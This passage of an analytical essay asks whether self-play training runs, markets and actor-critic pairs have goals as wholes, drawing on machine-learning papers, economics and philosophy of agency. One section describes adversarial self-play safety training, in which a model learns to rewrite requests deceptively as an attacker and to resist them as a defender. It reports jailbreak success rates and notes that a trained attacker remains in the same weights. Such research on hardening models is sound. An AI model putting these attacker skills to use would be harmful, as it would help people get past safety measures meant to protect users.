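Before it does so, SPIRAL subtracts a baseline from each reward. The baseline is a running average for that game and role, so a player in noughts and crosses gets no credit for the advantage of going first. Without baselines, the written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and average scores on reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent. As Li and colleagues explain, subtracting any number that does not depend on a player's own actions leaves the average gradient unchanged and affects only its noise, although *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) attributes "biased gradients" to a baseline shared by both roles. Baselines can keep training stable, but they cannot give the two roles a common objective.

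Self-play did improve performance outside the games. A model with four billion parameters raised its average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7 per cent. One of the larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gained just 2 points from self-play.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also tracked how often the model beat the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. It won 52.3 per cent of the time early in training, 51.7 per cent later and 50.9 per cent near the end. They take these rates as a sign of continued learning, but a network cycling through strategies in the disc game would also keep narrowly beating its recent predecessors forever. The model's results against an outside opponent are better evidence. Across six games, three of them absent from training, its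 average win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 18.7 per cent before training to 59.5 per cent after it.

*GameSmith* extends this method to 26 new games written by a language model, and shows how much self-play adds to imitation. Together with SPIRAL's three games, these come in 336 variants, about half of which change only how the game is written down. Li and colleagues first trained a model on games that a larger one had played against itself. This raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5 per cent, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. Across four models, the self-play stage added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. With SPIRAL's baselines instead of a new kind that pools information across games, two of the four models ended slightly worse than they started. Self-play can teach skills that carry over to mathematics, but imitation seems able to produce most of the same gain.

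### Setting problems and solving them

One network can also play two roles outside an ordinary game. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both sets and solves programming problems. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. The solver must find the hidden part, and a computer checks its answer by running the code. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If it succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer gets 1 − s, but the proposer gets nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. The proposer therefore gets the most reward for problems that the solver rarely but sometimes solves.

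For any problem that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, the two basic rewards again add up to a constant, (1 − s) + s = 1. A penalty of half a point for wrong answers makes the full total rise somewhat with the solver's success. Zhao and colleagues write the two rewards as a single objective for the shared weights, but their training does not follow its full gradient. That gradient would include a push for the solver to fail, because failure raises the proposer's reward. In their training, each response gets credit only for its own role's reward, measured against a separate baseline for each of the six combinations of role and problem type.

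Outside the training task, a seven-billion-parameter model already specialised in code gained 15.2 points on mathematics tests and 5.0 on programming tests, although it saw no human-written problems during this stage. For a general model of the same size, the overall average was 46.8 when both the proposer and the solver were trained and 45.4 when only the solver was. The proposer's reward therefore contributed modestly, and most of the gain came from having a supply of problems with checkable answers.

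Later systems vary the proposer's reward. *SPADE* (2026) describes one that rewards a model for posing questions that it sometimes but not always answers correctly. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem in ordinary language, along with equations and code, and the solver has to reconstruct the equations and code from the description. The paper argues that practice at solving also helps the model propose valid problems, because both roles use the same weights. If so, training on one role's reward can improve the model's performance in the other role.

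### Attack and defence in the same weights

The roles are most sharply opposed in Liu, Jiang and colleagues' *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). The model first plays the attacker, rewriting a request to make it more deceptive, and then plays the defender, answering the rewritten request. A separate model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender earns points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering innocent ones. The attacker's score on each of these is the negative of the defender's. Both roles also earn points for using the right format, and the attacker earns points for keeping the original request's harmful or innocent intent.

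If we add up both roles' rewards, the safety terms cancel, leaving only a reward for correct formatting and faithful rewriting. Maximising the total would therefore not train the model to be safer. The actual update instead credits each role's responses with that role's own reward, after subtracting the role's average reward and dividing by the spread of its rewards. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found this separate scaling critical to learning from opposite rewards.

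Self-play made the defender safer. On one set of adversarial requests, a model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers 74 per cent of the time before this training. Training it only as a defender against a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 51 per cent, and self-play reduced it to 27 per cent. Self-play also lowered the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 37 to 21 per cent. Adding ordinary examples of good answers to the training restored the win rate to 38 per cent, but raised the rate of harmful answers to 37 per cent. This version also resisted attack methods not used in its training, and the success rate of one of them, PAIR, fell from 22 to 11 per cent.

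Self-play also made the attacker's tactics more varied. When the defender stayed fixed, 86 per cent of the attacks relied on one tactic, but when the defender learned too, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. This is easy to explain if the attacker has its own reward, since a tactic stops earning reward once the defender has learned to resist it.

There is also a theoretical guarantee that every request gets a safe answer if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium. The defender can always refuse and score zero, so at equilibrium it must score at least zero on average. If some request led to a score below zero, the attacker would switch to it, so the roles would not have been at equilibrium. The argument is sound for the opposed rewards, provided that refusal scores zero, but it doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium.

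### How many players there are

If we count as players only the parts that are trained to lower their own loss, self-play with shared weights has one player. At each step, its payoff is the score it would get by playing each role once against a frozen copy of itself. But its loss changes whenever the program replaces the copy, so the player can keep improving on its last version and still return to earlier strategies.

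*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a generator of false statements and a detector, freezing each in turn while the other learns. A part that stays frozen while the other changes must have its own weights, so this run has two players. Using past copies of a player as opponents doesn't add players. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid that learned football against recent versions of itself before the company transferred the result to a real robot. The company gave the model "a single objective: score". That objective belongs to one side, and the opponent had the same objective but tried to score in the opposite goal.

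To predict what a trained network will try to do in a particular game, we need to know its role as well as its weights. We can't infer this from the number of players in training. Two identical copies of AlphaZero playing each other have the same weights and incompatible goals. The model in Liu, Jiang and colleagues' experiment tries to obtain a harmful answer under one prompt and to avoid giving one under another. The weights matter more for predicting what a network can do, because a skill learned in one role may help in the other, or in mathematics.

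For behaviour within a game, then, the goal belongs to the network in a particular role. The weights alone are not enough to identify it, and neither is the fact that one player is a copy of another. Training a good defender this way therefore also leaves a trained attacker in the same weights, even if users only ever ask the model to defend.

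## The view that only the players have goals, as in a market

On the simplest account of a GAN or a self-play run, only the players have goals, and the path their parameters take together is a by-product. In *Smooth Markets*, Balduzzi and colleagues call an agent rational relative to an objective if it chooses its actions because it forecasts that they will improve that objective. Each player, which they call a firm, is rational relative to its own profit, but the firms taken together are not rational in this sense because they have no shared objective.

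The collective can still be predictable on this view. The gains that firms expect do not add up to the gains they get, but Balduzzi and colleagues find a related measure whose rates of change do add up. The measure is half the squared length of a firm's gradient, which reflects how much the firm still expects to gain by moving. For each firm, we can calculate how fast its measure would change if that firm alone kept moving. When every interaction is an exchange between two players, these rates add up to the true rate for all the firms moving at once, because the two sides of each exchange have equal and opposite effects. Balduzzi and colleagues call such a collective "legible".

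For example, we saw that a small penalty of (ε/2)wᵢ² for each player turns the circular path into an inward spiral. Because this game is legible, we can explain the spiral without tracing the path. Each separate rate is −ε times that player's squared slope, so expected gains keep shrinking. The runaway game, in which both players gain w₁w₂, is not legible, although it has a potential. At the point (1, 1), with ε = 0.1, the separate rates add up to −0.16, but the true rate is +1.46.

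Legibility is the best support for the view that only the players have goals. In a legible market, we can use the players' goals and exchanges to predict whether the whole market is settling down, and attributing a goal to the market would not improve that prediction. But the legibility theorem assumes infinitely small steps, and it can be used to predict whether expected gains are growing or shrinking, not which outcome the players will reach.

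### Drexler on collections of AI services

Balduzzi and colleagues cite Eric Drexler for the point about shared objectives. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues against the common assumption in AI safety that any group of very capable rational agents will act as one agent. He pictures advanced AI as many separate services, such as translators, planners and critics. Suppose each service meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a set of consistency requirements on choices. Like any agent that meets them, it then acts as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function.

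A collection of agents that each have goals need not have a goal of its own. There is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one. Rational agents can also end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have reached, which a single agent maximising their joint interests would avoid. Some services may even work against each other to their users' benefit, as when one proposes plans and another criticises them. Drexler gives GANs as an example of such opposition. His most basic objection is that modelling the agents as a single entity leaves out an outsider's choice between dealing with one agent and dealing with its competitor.

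These arguments show that a collection of rational agents need not maximise anything, but they don't rule out that it could. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a system that behaves as a single agent, and considers it a real concern that troublesome agent-like behaviour could emerge unintentionally. The objection about separate communication is also weaker than it looks, since customers can ring different departments of a company without doubting that the company has aims.

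### Hayek's two kinds of economy

Economists had argued about the same question for decades. Friedrich Hayek complained that people use the word "economy" for two different things. In *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (1968), he defined an economy proper as a household, firm or other organisation that arranges its resources to serve a single ranking of ends. A market connects many such economies, each with its own ranking. Hayek proposed calling the market order a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb meaning "to exchange".

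Hayek argued that a market order, which he called a catallaxy, cannot serve a single ranking of ends and should not be made to. Nobody fully knows the ends that people pursue through a market, so nobody can judge the market by how well it achieves them. This is a good argument against judging a market as if it were a firm. It is a weaker argument that the market has no goal, because a ranking that nobody knows might still describe what the market does.

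Hayek also gave competition an aim. He wrote that it comes as close as any known method to making people produce whatever they produce at the lowest possible cost. This leaves open which goods they make and who gets them, and Hayek thought luck would partly determine people's shares. But a market might fail to reach low-cost production, and expecting it to move towards that outcome leads to some correct predictions. Low-cost production is therefore a modest goal by the working definition, so Hayek only partly supports the view that the market as a whole has no goal.

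### When a crowd buys like one person

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that individual maximisation does not produce collective rationality. He also argues that it is not generally accurate to treat all the consumers in a country as one "representative" consumer who maximises a utility function, as many economic models do. If it were, a market would have a goal in a fairly strong sense.

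In the 1950s, the economist William Gorman worked out the conditions under which total demand depends only on prices and total income. An Engel curve shows how much of a good a person buys at each level of income. Jackson and Yariv (2018) explain in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that, for each good, everyone's curve must be a straight line with the same slope. Rich and poor then spend an extra pound in the same way, so moving a pound from one person to another leaves total purchases unchanged. Real people's spending differs too much to meet these conditions.

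There is a test for whether demand could come from a utility function, and it closely resembles the test for a potential. Let xᵢ be the amount of good i that a consumer buys, which depends on all the prices p and on income y. The Slutsky matrix, named after the economist Eugen Slutsky, has the entries

Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂y.

The first term is the change in purchases of good i when good j becomes more expensive. A price rise also makes the consumer poorer, and the second term adds just enough income to offset that. If the consumer maximises a utility function, this matrix must be symmetric.

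Let e be the least money that the consumer needs to reach a given level of utility. If apples go up by a penny and the consumer buys ten, e rises by about ten pence. The slope of e in each price is therefore the amount bought, and the Slutsky matrix is the table of second derivatives of e. This matrix and the Jacobian of a game with a potential are both symmetric because each contains the second derivatives of a single function. The Slutsky matrix must also be negative semidefinite, which implies, among other things, that people buy no more of a good when its price rises and they are compensated for the increase. A potential's second derivatives need not meet this condition, so the runaway game could have a potential with no maximum.

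We can now see what goes wrong in a crowd. Suppose that every consumer k has a symmetric matrix. The matrix for their total demand is the sum of these matrices plus a leftover term,

Xⱼmᵢ − Σₖ xⱼᵏmᵢᵏ.

Here Xⱼ is the total amount bought of good j and xⱼᵏ is consumer k's part of it. The number mᵢᵏ is how much more of good i consumer k buys with an extra pound, and mᵢ is the average of these numbers, weighted by how people share each extra pound of total income. Nothing makes this term symmetric in general. Under Gorman's condition all the mᵢᵏ are equal, the two parts cancel, and the crowd passes the test. The crowd also passes if each person always divides income between goods in a way that depends only on prices, and everybody's share of total income stays fixed. (With only two goods the matrix is always symmetric, so a crowd can fail this test only when there are three or more.)

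Jackson and Yariv require a representative to have the same type of preferences as the people it represents, not just a utility function. They prove that when each person consumes separately, this is possible only if utility is linear in consumption, which economists almost never assume. A similar difficulty arises when two people share the same reward. Suppose one has a constant relative risk aversion of 0.2 and the other 0.8, where relative risk aversion measures how strongly a person avoids gambling a given fraction of what they have. The equally weighted sum of their utilities has a relative risk aversion of 0.5 when the reward is 1 but only 0.24 when it is 100, so no person with a constant level can represent them. The sum is still a utility function, so this example shows only that the pair's goal differs in form from each member's.

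A representative consumer may predict a group's total purchases perfectly and still be a poor guide to what its members want. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which two consumers' total purchases match those of a single utility maximiser. This representative prefers situation *a* to situation *b*, although both consumers prefer *b* to *a*. Kirman concludes that economists should not use representatives to judge policies, which seems right. Yet the example is awkward for the view that only the parts have goals, because the representative's utility function correctly predicts the pair's total purchases while conflicting with what both consumers want.

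### How badly a crowd can behave

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved the most famous results about crowds in the early 1970s. They studied excess demand, which is what people want to have at given prices minus what they already own. Kirman lists the three properties that carry over from individuals to the total:

- It changes continuously with prices.
- Its total value is zero, since people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
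- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu showed that any function with these properties is the total excess demand of some group of ordinary utility maximisers, as long as no price gets too close to zero, so no other property of individual demand has to carry over to the total. A crowd may therefore choose one collection of goods when it could have had another, then choose the other when it could have had the first, which a textbook consumer never does. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch found in 1986 that a crowd can still behave in almost any way even when everybody has identical preferences and nearly the same income.

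These theorems resemble the result that every continuous dynamical system is the joint update of some game, and they have the same limitation. They show that each of these strange behaviors occurs in some economy, but not how common such economies are. Yves Balasko pointed out that demand must follow further rules as some prices approach zero, which narrows the range of possibilities, although Kirman does not think this affects the main point.

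Differences between people can also make their collective behaviour more orderly. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income band contains a smaller share of the population, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, even though this need not be true of every individual. The economy then has a single, stable equilibrium. Kirman rejects that income distribution as unrealistic but regards the result as an important step. Jean-Michel Grandmont obtained a similar result for people with widely spread preferences, who need not maximise anything but only keep within their budgets. In the extreme case, the crowd behaves exactly like one utility maximiser.

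Kirman argues that this maximiser does not meaningfully represent the people. That is fair if "represent" means sharing their interests. But his point also implies that a crowd can act as if it had a goal when its members do not, which is the reverse of what the market comparison is supposed to show.

### Two traders with the same totals and different choices

A newer version of the argument comes from AI safety, where John Wentworth argued in 2019 that a market of utility-maximising traders maximises no utility function, although nobody can exploit it. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) restates this argument and then rejects it.

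Exploiting an agent means getting it to give up resources for nothing. An agent that will pay a penny each time to swap apples for pears, pears for plums, and plums for apples can lose money forever. An agent with a utility function can't be exploited this way, because utility can't rise at every step of a cycle. Wentworth compares this to an electric field. Moving an electron from one point to another takes the same energy by every route, so a round trip takes no net energy. Fields with this property are called conservative, and they are exactly the fields that have a potential.

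Wentworth uses markets to argue that an agent can lack a utility function without having circular preferences. Its preferences may instead be incomplete, so that it refuses to swap *a* for *b* and also refuses to swap *b* for *a*. A market's preferences are incomplete because its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and outsiders cannot infer that distribution from prices.

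Suppose Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms with each other and with outsiders. Alice's utility is 2 ln p + ln m, where p and m are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms she has, so she always keeps two thirds of her wealth in peppers. Bob's utility is ln p + 2 ln m, so he keeps one third of his in peppers. A mushroom costs one pepper at first, and each trader has goods worth 90 peppers, so Alice has 60 peppers and 30 mushrooms, and Bob has 30 peppers and 60 mushrooms.

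In one history, the price of a mushroom jumps to 8 peppers and then drifts slowly back to 1. The jump raises Alice's wealth to 60 + 8 × 30 = 300 and Bob's to 30 + 8 × 60 = 510. Both then sell mushrooms to outsiders until their wealth is divided as they like it. As the price drifts down they keep buying mushrooms back, a few at a time, at prices that only just make each trade worthwhile. Their utilities therefore stay the same during the drift. In the other history, the price drifts up to 8 and then drops suddenly to 1. The price starts and finishes at 1 in both cases, but the traders end up with different holdings:

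| | Jump up, drift down | Drift up, jump down |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's wealth | 150 | 127.5 |
| Bob's wealth | 127.5 | 150 |
| Peppers held by both together | 142.5 | 135 |
| Mushrooms held by both together | 135 | 142.5 |

Each pair of totals is worth 277.5 peppers at the final price. In each history, an outsider offers to swap 7.5 mushrooms for 7.5 peppers, or the reverse, whichever would turn that history's totals into the other's. Alice and Bob refuse both times. Each already has the best mix they can afford at this price, so at least one of them would lose however they divided the swap. No utility function over their total holdings can explain both refusals, since it would have to rank each pair of totals above the other.

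Nobody can exploit Alice and Bob, because neither accepts a trade that leaves them worse off. Describing the market by who owns what, instead of by its totals, would show how wealth is distributed, but the market's preferences would still have gaps wherever a change helps Alice and hurts Bob.

If Alice and Bob always had equal wealth, they would together buy like a single consumer who puts half of the total wealth into each good. Their purchases differ from that consumer's because price changes shift wealth between them, and the size of the shift depends on whether the price changes suddenly or gradually.

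One example shows that not every market has a utility function over its total holdings, but it doesn't show how many markets lack one. People discussing Wentworth's argument searched the economics literature for a general theorem and found none. The closest result they found ruled out only utility functions of a restricted form.

### Whether traders would fill the gaps by contract

Wentworth changed his mind after an objection from Nate Soares, another alignment researcher. In the 2019 model, traders could exchange goods but not make contracts. Wentworth and Lorell argue that traders who can make contracts have a reason to fill the gaps in their joint preferences.

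John Wentworth and David Lorell use the example of a pizza they share. John gives pepperoni 3 points, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. David gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. They change the topping only if both prefer the new one, so John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would like to switch from mushroom to pepperoni, but they may never be offered that switch directly.

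So they agree in advance to give up some vetoes. Suppose that over many evenings they expect 20 chances to move from mushroom to anchovy and 40 to move from anchovy to pepperoni. Each move to anchovy costs John 1 point and gives David 2, while each move to pepperoni gives John 2 and costs David 1. If they allow every move, John gains 60 points and David gains nothing. If David instead tosses a coin to decide whether to allow each move to pepperoni, about half of those moves happen, and John and David each gain about 20 points. They then eat anchovy about as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom about 20 times.

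Wentworth and Lorell claim that such an improvement exists whenever the group prefers one option to another and has a preference gap between each of them and some third option. Once no such case remains, the group's choices fit a utility function. They also challenge economists with the argument that if markets lack a representative agent, somebody could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts.

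This is an intuitive sketch with several acknowledged weak points. John and David must agree on which offers are likely, although traders who disagree might be able to use bets or insurance instead. The traders look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they decide on each swap. The value they place on a topping may also change, for instance if they learn that somebody will soon trade a sausage pizza for a mushroom one. A contract would then need rules for changing circumstances instead of a fixed ranking.

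A more ordinary obstacle is the cost of making a deal. Two friends can settle this over dinner, but millions of traders would have to find one another, agree on fair terms and trust everybody to keep to them. That may cost more than the unclaimed fee is worth. The reply shows that traders who could bargain cheaply would have a reason to act more like a single agent, but not that existing markets already do.

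### How training differs from a market

Players in training have nothing like Alice's and Bob's wealth. Money in *Smooth Markets* is only a bookkeeping device. No player has a budget, so a generator that has lost for a thousand steps can change its parameters as freely as one that has won. There are no prices either. In plain gradient training, the next joint update depends only on the current parameters, not on a hidden distribution of wealth. (Optimisers such as Adam also use past gradients, but they do not track which player has been winning.) Wentworth's explanation for why a market lacks a utility function therefore does not apply to training.

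A trader can also refuse to trade. Alice and Bob therefore exchange goods only when both expect to benefit, so the sum of their utilities rises with every exchange. A generator has to face the discriminator whether or not it benefits. Similarly, in the circular game, player 2's moves keep lowering player 1's profit, and player 1 cannot refuse them.

Gradient players cannot make contracts, since each one's update treats the others as fixed. In a strictly zero-sum game, contracts would not help two players anyway, because any outcome that is better for one is worse for the other. Wentworth and Lorell's construction then treats the pair as indifferent between all outcomes and gives them a constant utility function, which the working definition excludes as a trivial goal.

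The largest difference is that Alice and Bob have no common utility function because they sometimes refuse to move in either direction, whereas the players in the circular game have no common objective because they keep moving in circles, with both expecting to gain from every step. If the players in the circular game had money and would pay half of their expected gain for permission to make each move, an outsider could collect π on every lap of a circle of radius 1, forever. Nobody could do this to Wentworth's market, so the fact that markets are hard to exploit is no evidence that a training run without a potential is hard to exploit.

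## The view that the whole can have a goal its parts lack

Some pairs of players behave much more like a single agent than traders in a market do. Many programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, for example, contain an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, and it makes the critic's predictions more accurate.

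In an actor-critic pair, neither player maximises reward. The actor's score is the critic's prediction, even when that prediction is too high. The critic is scored only on accuracy, so it can score well where there is no reward by predicting none. Yet people use such pairs because together they are good at getting reward.

Suppose the actor presses button A or button B. Button A lights a lamp with probability 0.2, and button B lights it with probability 0.7. A reward of 1 arrives with probability 0.9 if the lamp is lit and 0.1 if it is dark. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for A and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for B. The critic minimises its average squared error by predicting these two numbers, and the actor presses B because its prediction is higher. If we swap the 0.9 and 0.1, so that the reward usually comes when the lamp is dark, the averages become 0.74 for A and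 0.34 for B. The critic's predictions change to match, and the actor switches to A.

### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for this kind of switch. It defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, for example, would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

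The test distinguishes events from the rules behind them. Object-level variables record what happens on one occasion, such as which button the actor presses. Mechanism variables record the rules, such as the probability that button B lights the lamp, or the actor's rule for choosing a button. The experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether another changes in response, while holding the rest fixed.

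In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It has a 75 per cent chance of ending up on the square it heads for, and the cheese has a 90 per cent chance of being on the right. Heading right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the cheese had a 90 per cent chance of being on the left, heading right would work only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that had learned of the change would head left. Because the mouse would adapt to a change in how the cheese is placed, its move counts as a decision under the test.

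A further check identifies what the mouse values for its own sake. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to changes in the ice, so its position is only a means. The mouse would still respond to where the cheese is placed even if the cheese led to nothing else, so it values the cheese for its own sake.

Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they apply the test to an actor and a critic. The critic's rule responds directly when someone rewires the lamp or the reward, but the actor's rule responds only if the critic's predictions change. The actor's goal is therefore high predictions, the critic's goal is accurate predictions, and neither has reward as its goal.

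Kenton and colleagues report that in 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out a danger in choosing the wrong diagram for such a pair. Researchers often work out a system's incentives from a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Under the usual rule, a system has a reason to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from its decision to its score. Christiano noted that a diagram with the critic as the only agent looks reasonable. But neither the lamp nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's prediction to the critic's score, so the diagram wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence either.

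Kenton and colleagues reply that their test prevents this mistake by identifying the actor as an agent too. However, the usual rule for reading incentives covers only one agent, so it can't be applied to the corrected diagram. Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser diagram, which leaves out the critic and has a single agent choosing an action to obtain reward. In this diagram, the lamp and the reward both lie on the path, as they should. They call the diagram accurate but less detailed, without proving that it is.

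MacDermott and colleagues object that the test never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. We can describe the same mouse in the same maze with or without mechanism variables, but the test finds an agent only if we include them. So the result depends on labels the modeller has to choose before running the test. This is a good objection to the procedure but a weaker one to the idea behind it, because changing the probability that reward follows a lit lamp makes the actor press a different button, whatever we call that probability. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure needs no such labels, but they concede that it may not carry over to circumstances unlike those in which they measured.

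### How two agents can also be one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove that the coarser diagram is accurate for a simple actor-critic pair.

They first define an agent using a standard of rationality, which lists the strategies that a part with a given utility function could choose in each situation. Their main standard lists the part's best responses. A part is an agent relative to a utility function if its actual strategy is on the list in every situation. To exclude empty cases, they call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two situations. This condition excludes less than the working definition of a goal does. Every strategy is a best response to a constant utility function, so a part that changed its behaviour for no reason would still count as a non-trivial agent.

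They then ask when a simpler model can replace a detailed one. A causal abstraction is a simpler model that merges or omits variables, with a dictionary for translating between the two models. To predict the effect of an intervention, such as rewiring the reward, we can either work it out in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and work out its effect in the simpler model. The abstraction is valid if both methods give the same answer for every intervention the dictionary covers. Several players count as one collective agent when a valid abstraction replaces them with a single agent.

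For the two buttons, the detailed model includes the critic's predictions. The simpler model has an agent that presses whichever button brings more reward on average. The table compares the choices in each model after several interventions.

| Intervention | Critic's predictions for A and B | Actor's choice | Choice that maximises reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 and 0.66 | B | B |
| Reward usually follows a dark lamp | 0.74 and 0.34 | A | A |
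| Button B lights the lamp with probability 0.1 | 0.26 and 0.18 | A | A |
| Someone fixes the critic's predictions | 0.90 and 0.10 | A | B |

The proof generalises the first three rows. The critic predicts the average reward for each button, whatever the probabilities are. The actor compares these predictions, so it makes the same comparison as an agent that maximises reward. The last row is consistent with the proof, because the simpler model has no critic and its dictionary doesn't cover tampering with one. We need the model with two players to predict what tampering would do.

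The proof also assumes that the critic's prediction is accurate for the button the actor doesn't press, which the critic's score doesn't require. Suppose the actor always presses A, and the critic predicts 0.26 for A and 0.10 for B. The actor keeps pressing A because its prediction is higher, so the error in the prediction for B never affects the critic's score. Neither can gain by changing alone, yet the pair gets 0.26 when it could get 0.66. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this outcome by assuming in their model that the predictions for both buttons are accurate. In training, the actor has to explore by sometimes pressing the button with the lower prediction.

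### A goal without a common objective

An exploring actor and its critic can have a goal as a pair even though their game has no potential. Let a be the probability that the actor presses B, and let q be the critic's prediction for B. The slope of the actor's score in a is q minus the prediction for A, so raising q increases this slope at the rate 1. The slope of the critic's score in q is 2a(0.66 − q), so raising a changes this slope at the rate 2(0.66 − q). A potential exists only if the two rates are equal everywhere, but they are equal only when q is 0.16. Reweighting the scores doesn't help, because the first rate is constant and the second varies with q.

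The pair still settles if the actor must press each button at least 5 per cent of the time and both players take small gradient steps. From any starting point, the critic's predictions approach 0.26 and 0.66. Once the prediction for B is higher, the actor moves towards pressing B as often as it can. If someone scrambles the predictions, the critic relearns them and the actor returns to B. The players don't cycle, because the correct predictions are the same whatever the actor does. By the working definition, the joint process has the goal of getting reward, except in the presses it uses to explore.

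Conversely, sharing an objective does not make two players one agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, each of two players chooses 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, and 1 if both choose 0. Neither receives anything if they differ. Once both have chosen 0, neither can gain by changing alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The two players can therefore behave in a way that the one-agent model rules out, so the model isn't a valid abstraction. It becomes valid if each player assumes when choosing that the other will respond as well as possible, because both then choose 1.

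When a human and a robot share a utility function, Kenton and colleagues' test assigns all their decisions to one agent. The researchers consider this an error and hope to correct it.

### Countries as agents

Collective agency can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country sets its pollution level by a vote. A citizen's utility is

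aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore like some pollution at home, because it comes with economic benefits, but each extra unit helps less and the world total harms everyone.

The researchers then reduced some citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new equilibrium. They tried to predict this equilibrium by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how to translate changes in the citizens' tastes into changes in their country's. The table compares the average errors on 500 new examples, added up over the five countries, with those of a baseline that always predicts the original pollution levels.

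| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under VCG, citizens report their tastes, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. The sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so the country acts exactly like one agent. The remaining error comes from imperfect learning. The success with median voting is more informative, because that rule doesn't guarantee that a country will act like a single citizen. Still, all the citizens' tastes came from the same fairly narrow ranges, which probably made the countries easier to predict.

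The random-dictator rule picks a citizen at random and follows that citizen's wishes. After each draw, the country acts for one person's utility, but the next draw may pick someone with different tastes. Some of the error comes from the lottery, because no fixed prediction could anticipate its result. The experiment therefore shows that a country run this way has no stable goal across draws, but it doesn't measure how incoherent the country is after any one draw.

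### What the proofs leave out

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, in Proposition 16, that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent in the simpler model if the strategies of its parts never respond to changes elsewhere. The result requires that every intervention in the simpler model has a counterpart in the detailed one, and that the simpler model preserves all the information on which the group acts.

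The last condition is needed because treating different inputs as the same can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a robot always turns left in dim light and right in darkness. A model that groups both as "not bright" would show the robot turning right more often as the nights grew longer, although its rule had not changed. When the condition holds, the proposition applies to a group of frozen networks, but not to players in training, whose strategies respond to one another.

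A more serious limit for self-play is that the models describe equilibria, and Jørgensen and colleagues concede that they do not capture players that cycle. In the circular game, an equilibrium model would put both players' parameters at zero, but players who start elsewhere keep circling. The proof about actors and critics therefore doesn't show that a pair of circling players has a goal.

### Conditions from philosophy and biology

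Some philosophers require more of a group agent than predictable behaviour. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it has states that represent the world and states that motivate it, and can process and act on both. Its members need not share beliefs or desires. An actor and a critic fit this description well. The critic's predictions represent what each button leads to, and the actor's preference for high predictions motivates the pair. They can act together even though the critic can't press a button and the actor has no information of its own about the lamp.

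Opponents in a game fit this view less well. If two copies of AlphaZero play each other, each can represent the position and search for a win, but the pair has no obvious motivation. Suppose evenly matched copies usually draw, and we call a draw the pair's goal. If one copy then makes a serious mistake, we would expect the other to steer the game back to a draw, but it will take the win.

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, gives a condition that explains the difference. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he argues that we can treat an evolved thing as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved to serve one overall goal and do not work against one another. An animal's heart and lungs both help it survive and reproduce. But some genes get into more than half of an animal's sperm at the expense of its other genes, which weakens this unity.

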